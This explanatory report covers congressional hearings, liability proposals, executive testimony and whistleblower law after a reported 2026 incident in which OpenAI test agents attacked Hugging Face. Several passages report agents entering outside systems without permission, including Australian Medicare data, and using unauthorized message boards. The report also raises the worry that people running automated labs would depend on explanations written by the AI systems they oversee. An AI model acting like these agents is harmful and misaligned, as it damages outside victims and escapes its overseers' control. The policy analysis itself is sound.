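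Hobbhahn proposed testing models throughout development instead of only before release. He wanted Congress to require embedded evaluations, in which independent researchers get the same access as a company's employees. He also asked for monitoring that can stop harmful actions, and for models whose reasoning people can read. Apollo promotes its own monitoring product, Watcher, on its website, so it could profit from some of these requirements.

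### Kokotajlo on automated AI research

Kokotajlo's main concern was automated AI research, which Moran had asked about at the 2025 hearing on China. Kokotajlo guessed that there was about a 50 percent chance that AI companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. Hobbhahn gave a similar timeline, saying that leading labs could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years, but he did not say how likely this was.

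He said people at the labs now act somewhat like managers of AI employees. In an automated lab, he said, they would be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, and would depend on explanations written by the systems they were overseeing. He expected swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He also quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who had recently written that he barely looks at raw code anymore and struggles to engage deeply with the model's explanations.

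Kokotajlo wanted Congress to require much more transparency, including the release of incident logs to outside parties. He also wanted to slow the race directly. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development. He suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10 percent, which would leave more for safety research and serving customers.

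Such a limit would be hard to enforce. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for its Superalignment team led to a dispute over which work counted as safety research. A company under a 10 percent cap would have a similar reason to classify research as something else, such as product development. Kokotajlo's proposal would need an agreed definition of AI research and an auditor who could see how the company used its chips.

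### If you break it, you pay for it

Hawley was more interested in making companies pay for damage than in limiting research. "If you break it, you pay for it," he told the witnesses. He said AI agents were products, and that a company should be responsible if its product crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank.

That sounds like strict liability, where the victim does not have to prove that the company was careless. But the bill Hawley had announced the day before would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk, which is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. Under Hawley's bill, a company that took reasonable precautions could cause damage and not have to pay for it. OpenAI might have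 a weaker defense over Hugging Face if Hawley could prove his claim that the company knew about the agents' behavior and carried on.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, wanted strict liability for the worst cases, in which an agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. He thought victims might already be able to sue under state negligence and product liability law, and that the Federal Trade Commission could use its power over unfair and deceptive practices. But he expected years of confusing case law without a new statute. Criminal law is also hard to apply because prosecutors often have to prove intent, a requirement lawmakers wrote with human defendants in mind.

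Ohm also suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, so that people could sue AI developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack. The law already lets some hacking victims sue. The change would matter most when no person intended the attack, as seems to have been the case in July.

The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the Hugging Face attack violated the state's computer-access law. The group sought not money but a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

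Liability has limits as a safety measure. Victims can sue only if they know what happened and whose agent did it, so Hawley's approach depends partly on the disclosure Painter wanted. Liability also does little about incidents inside a company's own network, and a lawsuit over a catastrophe would come too late.

### Gaudette on water utilities

Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, told senators about an attack closer to the hospital and bank failures Hawley feared. An AI system directed someone attacking a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, toward the network that runs the utility's equipment. The attempt failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords.

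A human attacker was using the AI in this case, so it was not a rogue agent. Gaudette said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial systems, not necessarily inventing new kinds of attack. His evidence supports basic precautions more than it supports fear of uncontrollable AI. He said many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff, money and visibility to monitor their own networks. He wanted Congress to update the laws on sharing threat information and to give utilities a clearer federal contact during an attack. Those measures would help against both human attackers and rogue agents.

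### Would China pause?

Gary Peters of Michigan, the full committee's senior Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place." Slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted development to continue with stronger safeguards. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, repeatedly warned that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life.

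Gallego asked why China's government, which had severely restricted the internet and social media, would suddenly let rogue AI agents "go crazy" in an economy and society it controlled so closely. Helen Toner had told the Senate in 2024 that China was regulating its AI industry heavily, which gives his argument some support.

Gallego was probably right about what Beijing wants, but Beijing may not be able to get it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though the company did not want them to. Gallego's argument also doesn't fully answer Ernst, because China could restrict how its companies use agents while still developing more capable ones. None of the five witnesses specialized in China, so the hearing was a poor place to resolve the disagreement.

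The argument over pausing also drew attention away from more modest proposals. Companies could report incidents, admit independent evaluators and pay for damage without halting development, though each would burden them somewhat. Kokotajlo's computing cap was the main proposal that would deliberately slow American companies. According to LaCasse, Kokotajlo suggested the cap would also slow China's progress. He may have meant that Chinese developers learn from American models, as witnesses at earlier hearings had claimed. If they do, an American slowdown would shrink the lead less than Ernst feared, though how much less is uncertain.

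### Why some Republicans distrusted the warnings

The doubts at the hearing were about whether the July attack justified regulation and whether the companies issuing warnings could be trusted. No senator appears to have denied that the attack happened. The day before the hearing, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson had met AI executives, who signed voluntary safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding." The commitments made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Blumenthal dismissed them, saying the companies could decide to stop being morally bound.

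Hawley's distrust led him to the opposite conclusion from Trump's. He said AI executives would announce that their product was out of control, deny responsibility for it, and then ask for an antitrust exemption and for regulations they could write themselves. He rejected all of this. His suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can often afford to comply with rules that would burden smaller rivals. But an exemption might also let competitors agree to slow down together, which each may be unwilling to do alone. Without one, any coordinated slowdown would probably have to come from the government.

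Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, asked how much of the danger was real and how much was "manufactured." It noted that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all endorsed slowing down, but doubted that any of them would slow down and let the others get ahead. The outlet had a point about the executives' incentives, but those incentives can't explain away the break-in, because it had a victim outside OpenAI and independent researchers had examined it.

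A more careful skeptic could fairly argue that the attack is weak evidence of how ordinary AI products behave, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. The attack still raises concern about the labs. They must run such tests to find out what their models can do, and the attack showed that a test could harm an outsider.

Some Republicans were wary of regulation but interested in more information. Ashley Moody of Florida asked about transparency, information sharing and incident reporting. Several senators supported Painter's call for more public reporting, though the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

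Kokotajlo said skeptics could check the executives' sincerity by tracking their companies' progress toward automated AI research. If the companies really slowed down, the trend lines would bend downward. Outsiders would need the companies' data to draw those lines, which is why he had asked Congress for transparency first.

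## Do company executives have to answer Congress?

Executives have to answer Congress only when a committee subpoenas them, and no congressional committee appears to have subpoenaed the head of an AI laboratory between 2024 and early December 2026. Laboratory heads could therefore choose which hearings to attend. Altman testified in May 2025 to a committee that wanted to help his industry grow, but declined in September 2026 to testify to a subcommittee investigating his company.

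Jensen Huang of Nvidia had a much harder time in December 2026, when members of Congress questioned him under oath for nearly 12 hours in private and more than three in public. But they asked mainly about chips reaching China and hardly at all about whether people could lose control of AI.

### Altman before the Commerce Committee

Cruz called the May 8, 2025 hearing to find ways to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). Altman appeared with Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD; Michael Intrator, chief executive of CoreWeave, which runs data centers for AI companies; and Brad Smith, president of Microsoft. Goldman described the senators as "largely friendly and deferential" in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (2025).

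The Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), shows that the executives mostly wanted help building infrastructure. Altman asked for certainty about permits and power supplies, easier entry for skilled foreign researchers, and clear legal rules for training models. Intrator wanted it to be easier to "build large things". Smith said the country would need half a million new electricians within a decade, and that a federal wetlands permit often took 18 to 24 months, roughly three times as long as state and local permits. Su wanted simple export rules that would let allies buy American chips.

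Altman wrote in his testimony that OpenAI was "confident" it would reach AGI during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. He sounded far more certain than Saunders had in 2024, but he defined AGI loosely, as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at a human level in many fields. He added that AGI would create new risks and that OpenAI tested its models "relentlessly".

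He mentioned none of this in his spoken opening statement. He put aside his script and told the senators about learning to program in the attic of his childhood home in St. Louis. Loss of control came up as a joke, when Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, said that he slept better about "Terminator and Skynet" knowing the witnesses were "behind the wheel". *Winning the AI Race* (2025), a summary by the consultancy Tiber Creek Group, lists the subjects discussed, from export controls to wireless connectivity, but does not include loss of control.

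Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to copy Europe and require government approval of AI in advance. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. At the 2023 hearing, he had proposed that a government agency license the most capable models, also a form of advance approval. When Schatz then asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said it was not, but that he had become more afraid of rules going too far. He did not tell Schatz which rules he wanted.

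Schatz had sent Altman 12 questions about safety the previous summer, and OpenAI had left several unanswered. At the hearing, he spent the rest of his turn on labels for AI-generated content, payment for training data, and how AI could improve government services. On the last subject, he offered Altman and Smith "15 seconds each for some cheerleading". Nine senators, including Schatz, later sent Altman written questions.

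Altman gave a more revealing answer to Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, agreeing that he would not want his child's best friend to be an AI bot. He then volunteered that people were relying on AI more and more for emotional support, and that this needed careful watching. Four months later, the parents told the Senate how such reliance had affected their children.

### Private meetings after the break-in

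Altman returned to Washington in July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. On July 29, he met privately with Moreno and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat. The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) also lists Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and describes the visit partly as a preview of OpenAI's next model.

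Altman told reporters that he had discussed the hack "a little bit", according to CNA's *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*. He said there had been many meetings about it, but that it was not the focus that day. Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also planned to see Altman and Huang that week. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* that Warner's spokesperson would not say what was on the agenda.

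The senators may have learned a good deal in these meetings, but outsiders can't tell because nobody appears to have published a record. Altman also had some control over how the time was split between the break-in and the model he was about to release.

House members asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by August 24, but the company provided only some of them, on August 31, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not neutral, but the dates it gives are specific. Casar complained to Altman that giving "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access was not the same as releasing the information publicly.

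### Altman declines to testify

According to Liu, Hawley said he had invited Altman to the hearing on September 30 and Altman had declined. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly explained why. The chair of the full Homeland Security Committee could have subpoenaed Altman without anyone else's agreement, but does not seem to have done so.

Altman's absence left unresolved Hawley's main allegation, that OpenAI knew about the agents' behavior and carried on. The outside researchers had not determined when OpenAI found out, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). They looked mainly at July 7 to 13, although agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May. Hawley also wrote that the researchers could not query the internal model involved in 95 percent of the attack activity. Altman, or a manager who had followed the tests, could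 have told senators when the first warning reached OpenAI's staff and who decided to carry on.

Altman may have had legal reasons to stay away. OpenAI could expect lawsuits over the break-in, and plaintiffs could have used his testimony against the company. This is a guess, and it is equally plausible that he saw little to gain from three hours with a hostile chairman.

OpenAI was still willing to tell Congress what laws it wanted. On September 9, the date of Hawley's letter, the company called for mandatory national safety requirements. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reported that these would include testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting. Around the start of October, Altman told Politico in an interview that there was "a lot of daylight" between OpenAI and Anthropic on regulation, according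 to ASPI (2026), an Australian think tank. Unlike a congressional committee, a reporter cannot demand documents or refer a false answer for prosecution.

It is unclear whether OpenAI met Hawley's October 1 deadline for written answers. ASPI reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had issued an investigative subpoena to compel OpenAI to provide information about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models.

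### Jason Kwon in Sydney

Six days after the Senate hearing, Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered questions in public before an Australian parliamentary committee. An OpenAI agent had reached non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, on June 18. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until September 10, when it emailed a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The company said the agent had not reached any personal health records.

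Kwon apologized, as OpenAI already had in a blog post, and said the company's response was "not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he added that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and so contacted their technical counterparts instead of ministers. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. That supports Senator Kim's statement in Washington the week before that many incidents may never become public.

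Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reported that Kwon said the share of OpenAI's computing power used to improve alignment had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". His 2024 letter to five senators had given no figure. The new figure is rough, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its 20 percent pledge, which was based on its much smaller capacity in 2023. But the Australian committee got closer to an answer than the senators had.

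Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory incident reporting and would now notify affected organizations before it fully understood what had happened. The company had warned the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours of discovering it. According to ASPI, that breach had also taken place in June, but OpenAI did not become aware of it until September 29, more than three months later.

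Altman did not go to Australia. A separate Australian Senate inquiry invited him and Amodei to a hearing in Canberra on October 1, but neither attended. Stan (2026) reported in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* that OpenAI said the invitation had come too late. The Straits Times wrote that Altman also declined to appear in Sydney, but Stan reported that the joint committee there had not asked him to come.

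Kwon's appearance shows that a senior executive could discuss rogue agents in public without revealing how to repeat the attack. OpenAI also had good reason to cooperate in Australia, where the government was one of the victims and was considering a mandatory reporting system and examining whether the breach had broken Australian law.

### Jensen Huang under oath

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also met privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2025, while technology companies were lobbying for permission to sell some chips to China. Most of the senators who attended declined to discuss the meeting, according to The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025). Kennedy skipped it because he did not consider Huang an "objective, credible source" on the subject. Exactly a year later, Huang testified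 in public before the same committee.

By then, the Justice Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and Nvidia customer, had smuggled chips to China. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing.

On December 1, 2026, leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China questioned Huang for nearly 12 hours. Only the two chairs, the two ranking members, a lawyer for each, and Huang's staff and lawyers attended, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, said Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had reached China in violation of export rules, though not specifically Nvidia's. Huang also said he had regularly deleted messages, including those with President Trump, and would preserve his messages from now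 on. The committees obtained a memo in which the White House gave him guidance on his testimony.

Huang was under oath, but Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs Foreign Affairs, said his most frequent answers were "I do not recall" and "I don't know." Members learned more the next day from Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, who told them that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job representing Nvidia to the government in China. Meeks complained that Jensen Huang had not mentioned this, KIOS reported. At the Senate hearing on December 3, Jensen Huang confirmed the request and said that she "had some good ideas", according to Daily Sabah.

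Huang also said more about smuggling in public than he reportedly had in private. He told senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. In November 2025, he had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips. Warren read that interview back to him and repeatedly reminded him that he was under oath, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Huang would not answer yes or no when she asked whether his earlier statements about Megaspeed were true. He still did not believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips, and he could not recall when he learned that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

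Nvidia had announced several changes before this questioning. On November 30, it said it would hire a chief compliance officer and require customers to use software that tracks its chips. Its board also created a committee on national security and export controls, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. OpenAI had made similar announcements just before hearings in 2024 and 2025. The coming testimony probably affected when Nvidia acted, but the company had other reasons, including the investigation of its customer and a scandal that had reduced its market value by $1.5 trillion.

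At the end of the hearing, senators voted to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, a Trump ally whose department controls chip exports, if he failed to appear on December 17. Daily Sabah reported no audible dissent. Republicans were therefore prepared to compel a member of their own party's administration to testify, and they could presumably have done the same to Altman. The most likely reason they did not is that senators broadly agree on keeping advanced chips from China's military but disagree about regulating AI.

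The hearing was titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage: Oversight of US Export Controls" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren said in her opening statement that the country needed to rein in "unlimited development of artificial intelligence", but she devoted nearly all of the rest to chip sales and corruption. In any case, Huang could not have told the committee much about how OpenAI or Anthropic test their models.

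### Private briefings and public testimony

The executives' appearances left very different records.

| Appearance | Under oath? | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, Senate Commerce, May 2025 | The printed record shows no oath | Full transcript |
| Altman, meetings with senators, July 2026 | Apparently not | His own brief remarks to reporters |
| Kwon, Australian joint committee, October 2026 | Unclear | Public hearing |
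| Huang, two House committees, December 1, 2026 | Yes | Members' accounts, with a transcript planned |
| Huang, Senate Banking, December 3, 2026 | Yes | Public hearing |

Companies have some good reasons to prefer private sessions. OpenAI could not safely describe an unfixed security flaw in public, and an executive may be more candid when the answer will not be on the news. Private sessions can also be much longer. Four members and their lawyers can press an executive on evasive answers for 12 hours, while a senator at a public hearing may have five minutes.

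Huang's interview was private, but it was conducted under oath and transcribed. Altman's July meetings seem to have had neither an oath nor a transcript, so if he had described the break-in inaccurately, nobody could later have compared his exact words with the evidence.

Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, had a similar difficulty with Huang. Ricketts said Huang had personally told members of the Banking Committee that chip smuggling was not an issue. If Huang said so in a private meeting, the public has only Ricketts's word for it. Warren had a stronger basis for her questions because she could quote a published interview.

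Public testimony can also be uninformative, as Altman's was in 2025. Senators did better with Huang partly because they could compare his answers with other evidence, including Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed and the Commerce Department's earlier request for its sales records. By September 2026, the outside researchers' report gave them comparable evidence about OpenAI. A closed, transcribed interview would have let Altman discuss security details and still left a record of when OpenAI knew about its agents' behavior. No committee appears to have conducted one by early December.

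## Are AI whistleblowers protected when they speak to Congress?

As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a whistleblower law for AI companies, so protection depends on what an employee reports. Someone who tells a senator about securities fraud may have strong protection, while someone who describes a dangerous but lawful practice usually has little, and the company may be free to fire her for speaking. This matters because committees can turn to employees when executives decline to testify. An engineer, for example, might know when a company first saw warning signs about its AI agents and who decided to continue.

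American employers can generally dismiss workers for any reason unless a law or contract forbids it. A whistleblower therefore needs a statute that covers her employer, the problem she reports and the person she tells.

### What federal law covers

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud against shareholders, including to a member or committee of Congress. It applies mainly to publicly traded companies, so it covers Google and Meta but generally not a privately owned laboratory. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies and offers rewards for some tips. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who goes only to Congress doesn't qualify. Both laws mainly address misconduct toward investors, and a laboratory can take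 a serious risk with public safety without deceiving any investor.

Trade-secret law has a similar gap. Since 2016, a person who confidentially gives a trade secret to a government official has been immune from trade-secret liability if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who shows a senator secret test results from a dangerous but lawful project may not be immune.

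The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. However, it protects only government employees, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. A less familiar law gives similar protection to employees of federal contractors and allows them to go to Congress. Several AI developers sell to the government, so their staff might be able to use this law. It is less certain that the law would cover a danger from a model unrelated to the government contract.

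Senators heard about this problem at the September 2024 hearing. Luskin (2024) published the exchange in *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry*. Toner said that a potential whistleblower would have to guess whether her concern was enough of a financial issue for the SEC. Saunders said employees did not know which part of the government would understand their concerns. Mitchell had tried to work out by herself when reporting a problem would break a confidentiality agreement, and described this as "you and you alone" against a company's lawyers. Blumenthal agreed that failing to build safety features into a product might be harmful but legal.

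### What protection comes from testifying?

Federal law protects congressional witnesses better from violence than from being fired. It is a crime to threaten people to stop them from testifying, or to injure them or damage their property because they testified. A separate provision makes it a crime to retaliate by harming someone's livelihood, but it covers people who give a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offense. Threatening to fire a witness before a hearing may therefore be a crime even though firing her a month after it may not be.

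A subpoena helps a witness who has signed a confidentiality agreement, because a private contract isn't a valid reason to defy Congress. A witness who wants to talk can ask for a "friendly" subpoena and then say that the law required her to answer. But only the committee's chair or a majority of its members can authorize one, so an employee who has confided in a senator from the minority party may have to testify without one.

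Witnesses generally can't be successfully sued for defamation over relevant testimony. Senators have broader immunity and can publish a leaked document at a hearing without legal risk, but that immunity does not cover the employee who leaked it.

### California and other states

California already barred employers from retaliating against employees who testify to a public body about a suspected violation of law. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also protects some warnings about frontier AI that involve no violation. These warnings must concern a catastrophic danger, which Sayidali and colleagues summarize as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

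SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Protected employees can go to California's attorney general, a manager with power over the problem, or "a federal authority". The law doesn't specify whether "a federal authority" includes a congressional committee.

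SB 53 may help other employees indirectly. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that ignores its framework may now be breaking state law. An engineer who reported this could rely on California's older whistleblower statute even if safety was not part of her job.

New York's law is broader. It covers substantial and specific dangers and lists Congress among the bodies an employee can warn, but the employee must usually try to tell the employer first. In 2026, Utah considered a frontier AI bill that would have let whistleblowers sue. The White House called the whole bill "unfixable," and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

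### Grassley's bill

On May 15, 2025, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with fellow Republicans Blackburn and Hawley and Democrats Coons, Klobuchar and Schatz. Hawley, Blackburn and Klobuchar had questioned the insiders in September 2024, and Grassley and Schatz had written to OpenAI that summer.

The bill would give the witnesses much of what they had asked for. The text, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report three kinds of problem:

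- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology
- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security

Saunders's testimony that engineers could have stolen OpenAI's models would fit the first category. That category is about people acquiring the technology, so a warning about agents that might break out of a test would have to fit the third.

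An employee could take these concerns to a regulator, the Justice Department, a supervisor, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill separately protects testimony in a congressional investigation. It would cover an employee who "reasonably believes" what she reports, even if she turns out to be wrong. That is somewhat stricter than the good-faith test Luskin describes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, because a sincere but unreasonable fear would not qualify.

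An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. The remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses and legal costs.

The bill adopts the procedures and burdens of proof that already apply to airline safety whistleblowers. Under those rules, an employee has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company then loses unless it can show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That would help AI employees considerably, because companies rarely admit to retaliation. But the same rules give airline employees only 90 days to file a complaint. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a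 six-year time limit, but in the bill's text that limit applies to lawsuits. An employee who waited a year might miss the deadline for the complaint she has to file before suing.

Employees could not waive these rights by contract, and a company could not force them into arbitration before they sought relief. The ban on retaliation would also cover "post-employment" terms. That might stop a company from excluding a critic from share sales, an issue Kwon left unanswered in 2024.

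### Why the bill had not passed

Senator Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. A coalition of 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, to support the bill, according to Grassley's office. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* listed no further action by June 2026.

That month, Grassley and Coons also proposed nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in November. It is unclear who objected or why. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. One was the kill switch bill that Paul stopped, and Grassley's may have been the other.

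Lawmakers were still negotiating the defense bill in early December, and it was unclear whether it would include the whistleblower language. If the language is left out, Grassley's bill will expire in January. Half of its original sponsors are Democrats, so it could return under the new majority.

### Is the bill too narrow?

Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest of the current proposals, but argue that it doesn't yet address all the pressures that keep AI employees quiet. Legal 500 notes that the bill offers no financial reward, unlike the SEC's program. An AI researcher may have millions of dollars in equity, and double back pay will not compensate her if other companies decide not to hire her.

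The bill also leaves out some useful informants. It does not protect an employee who goes to a reporter, although reporters have exposed much of what Congress knows about AI companies. It covers people a company pays for work, so it might exclude an unpaid outside tester or a board member, as Toner was at OpenAI. It also does not create the expert contact in government that Saunders wanted.

Another weakness is that the bill protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure. Trade-secret law gives immunity for reporting suspected lawbreaking, but a danger may break no law. A company could argue that an employee who gave Congress secret documents about such a danger acted unlawfully. The ban on waivers should defeat an argument based on a confidentiality agreement alone, but an explicit exemption from trade-secret liability would be safer for the employee.

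Companies could object that the bill is too broad. It applies to any employer whose workers report an AI problem, so a bank or hospital could face claims as well as a frontier laboratory. The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is also vague. Engineers often disagree about whether a product is ready, and a company might worry that it would be difficult to fire anyone who lost such an argument.

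Security is a more serious concern. An employee could disclose an unfixed flaw or details of a model's weapons capabilities to any member of Congress, including one whose office is not equipped to protect that information. A leak could help the people the security rules are meant to keep out.

The danger of disclosing sensitive information is a better argument for secure reporting channels than for leaving AI employees unprotected. The National Whistleblower Center compares these employees with those in nuclear and airline safety. Nuclear workers also handle dangerous information, and they have had federal whistleblower protection for decades. Congress could direct the most sensitive AI reports to staff with security clearances while protecting an employee who reports in good faith to the wrong office.

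### What happened after Meta's whistleblowers testified

The Senate has heard from several Meta insiders whose cases are older than those of the AI witnesses, so it is easier to see what followed. The best known is Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the SEC, Congress and the press before she testified on October 5, 2021.

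| Witness | Documents | Regulators and courts | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frances Haugen, October 2021 | Internal research, including on Instagram and teenage girls | States investigated, sued and settled; no public SEC penalty found | Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act; not enacted |
| Arturo Béjar, November 2023 | A survey of teenagers' experiences and his emails to executives | States had already sued | Senate passed a version of the same bill in 2024; not enacted |
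| Sarah Wynn-Williams, April 2025 | Internal records about Facebook's dealings with China | No public penalty found | No law found |
| Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, September 2025 | Employee disclosures about child safety research in virtual reality | No public penalty found | No law found |

Haugen's documents mattered because they recorded what the company had said internally, so people could debate what its research meant without relying on her memory. One slide read, in part, that Instagram made "body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure was less alarming than it looked because it referred to girls who already had such issues.

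About six weeks after she testified, state attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram. They had already objected to the company's plans for children months earlier, but her documents gave them much more to investigate. Thirty-three states sued Meta together in October 2023. A case brought by four states went to trial on August 18, 2026. Eight days later, 52 attorneys general announced the settlement of up to $17.1 billion, according to *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to let an independent auditor check its compliance.

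The settlement came nearly five years after Haugen's testimony, and Congress had still not passed the Kids Online Safety Act. States could act without waiting for Congress because they already had consumer protection laws and the power to demand evidence.

Béjar, a former engineering director, added corroboration by pointing senators to a survey that found about one in eight Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. He had emailed the results to Zuckerberg on the day Haugen testified, which made it harder for Meta to say that its leaders did not know. But the states had sued two weeks before Béjar's hearing, so his testimony could not have prompted the case.

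Wynn-Williams's experience shows how a company can use a contract against a witness. She had signed a severance agreement with Facebook, and in March 2025 an emergency arbitrator temporarily barred her from promoting her critical memoir. She testified in April anyway. Hawley said Meta was threatening her with damages of $50,000 for each breach. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality". Grassley's ban on forced arbitration is meant for cases like hers, but it covers only AI disclosures, so a former employee's claims about Facebook's work with China would qualify only where they involved AI.

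Sattizahn and Savage, who had researched risks to children in virtual reality, testified that Meta had suppressed or interfered with such research. Other current and former employees had given Congress supporting documents. Meta denied the allegations and said it had approved nearly 180 studies in the part of the company that works on virtual reality. As of December 2026, the testimony and documents do not seem to have led to any law or major penalty.

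The Meta cases suggest that insiders are most likely to bring about accountability when they have documents, corroboration from someone else, and an agency or court that can act on the evidence. They also suggest that Congress is seldom the institution that acts. OpenAI's exit agreements are a partial exception, since the company withdrew its terms within days of a press report based on leaked documents. But withdrawing them cost OpenAI little, and employees who expose a more profitable practice will find it harder to change without an agency's support.

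In 2024, Saunders brought senators a first-hand account but no public documents, and no federal regulator had clear responsibility for the security of AI models. Grassley's bill would make it safer for whistleblowers to bring documents, but it would not create such a regulator. The Labor Department would decide only whether a company had retaliated, not whether its model was dangerous.

### The dismissal at OpenAI

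In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues write that in the preceding weeks she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She denied it.

The timing is suspicious, but it does not show which account is true. A company could invent a complaint to get rid of a critic, and an executive who has raised safety concerns could also have broken the rules. Deciding between the two accounts would require the complaint, the date OpenAI received it, and evidence of how the company had treated similar complaints.

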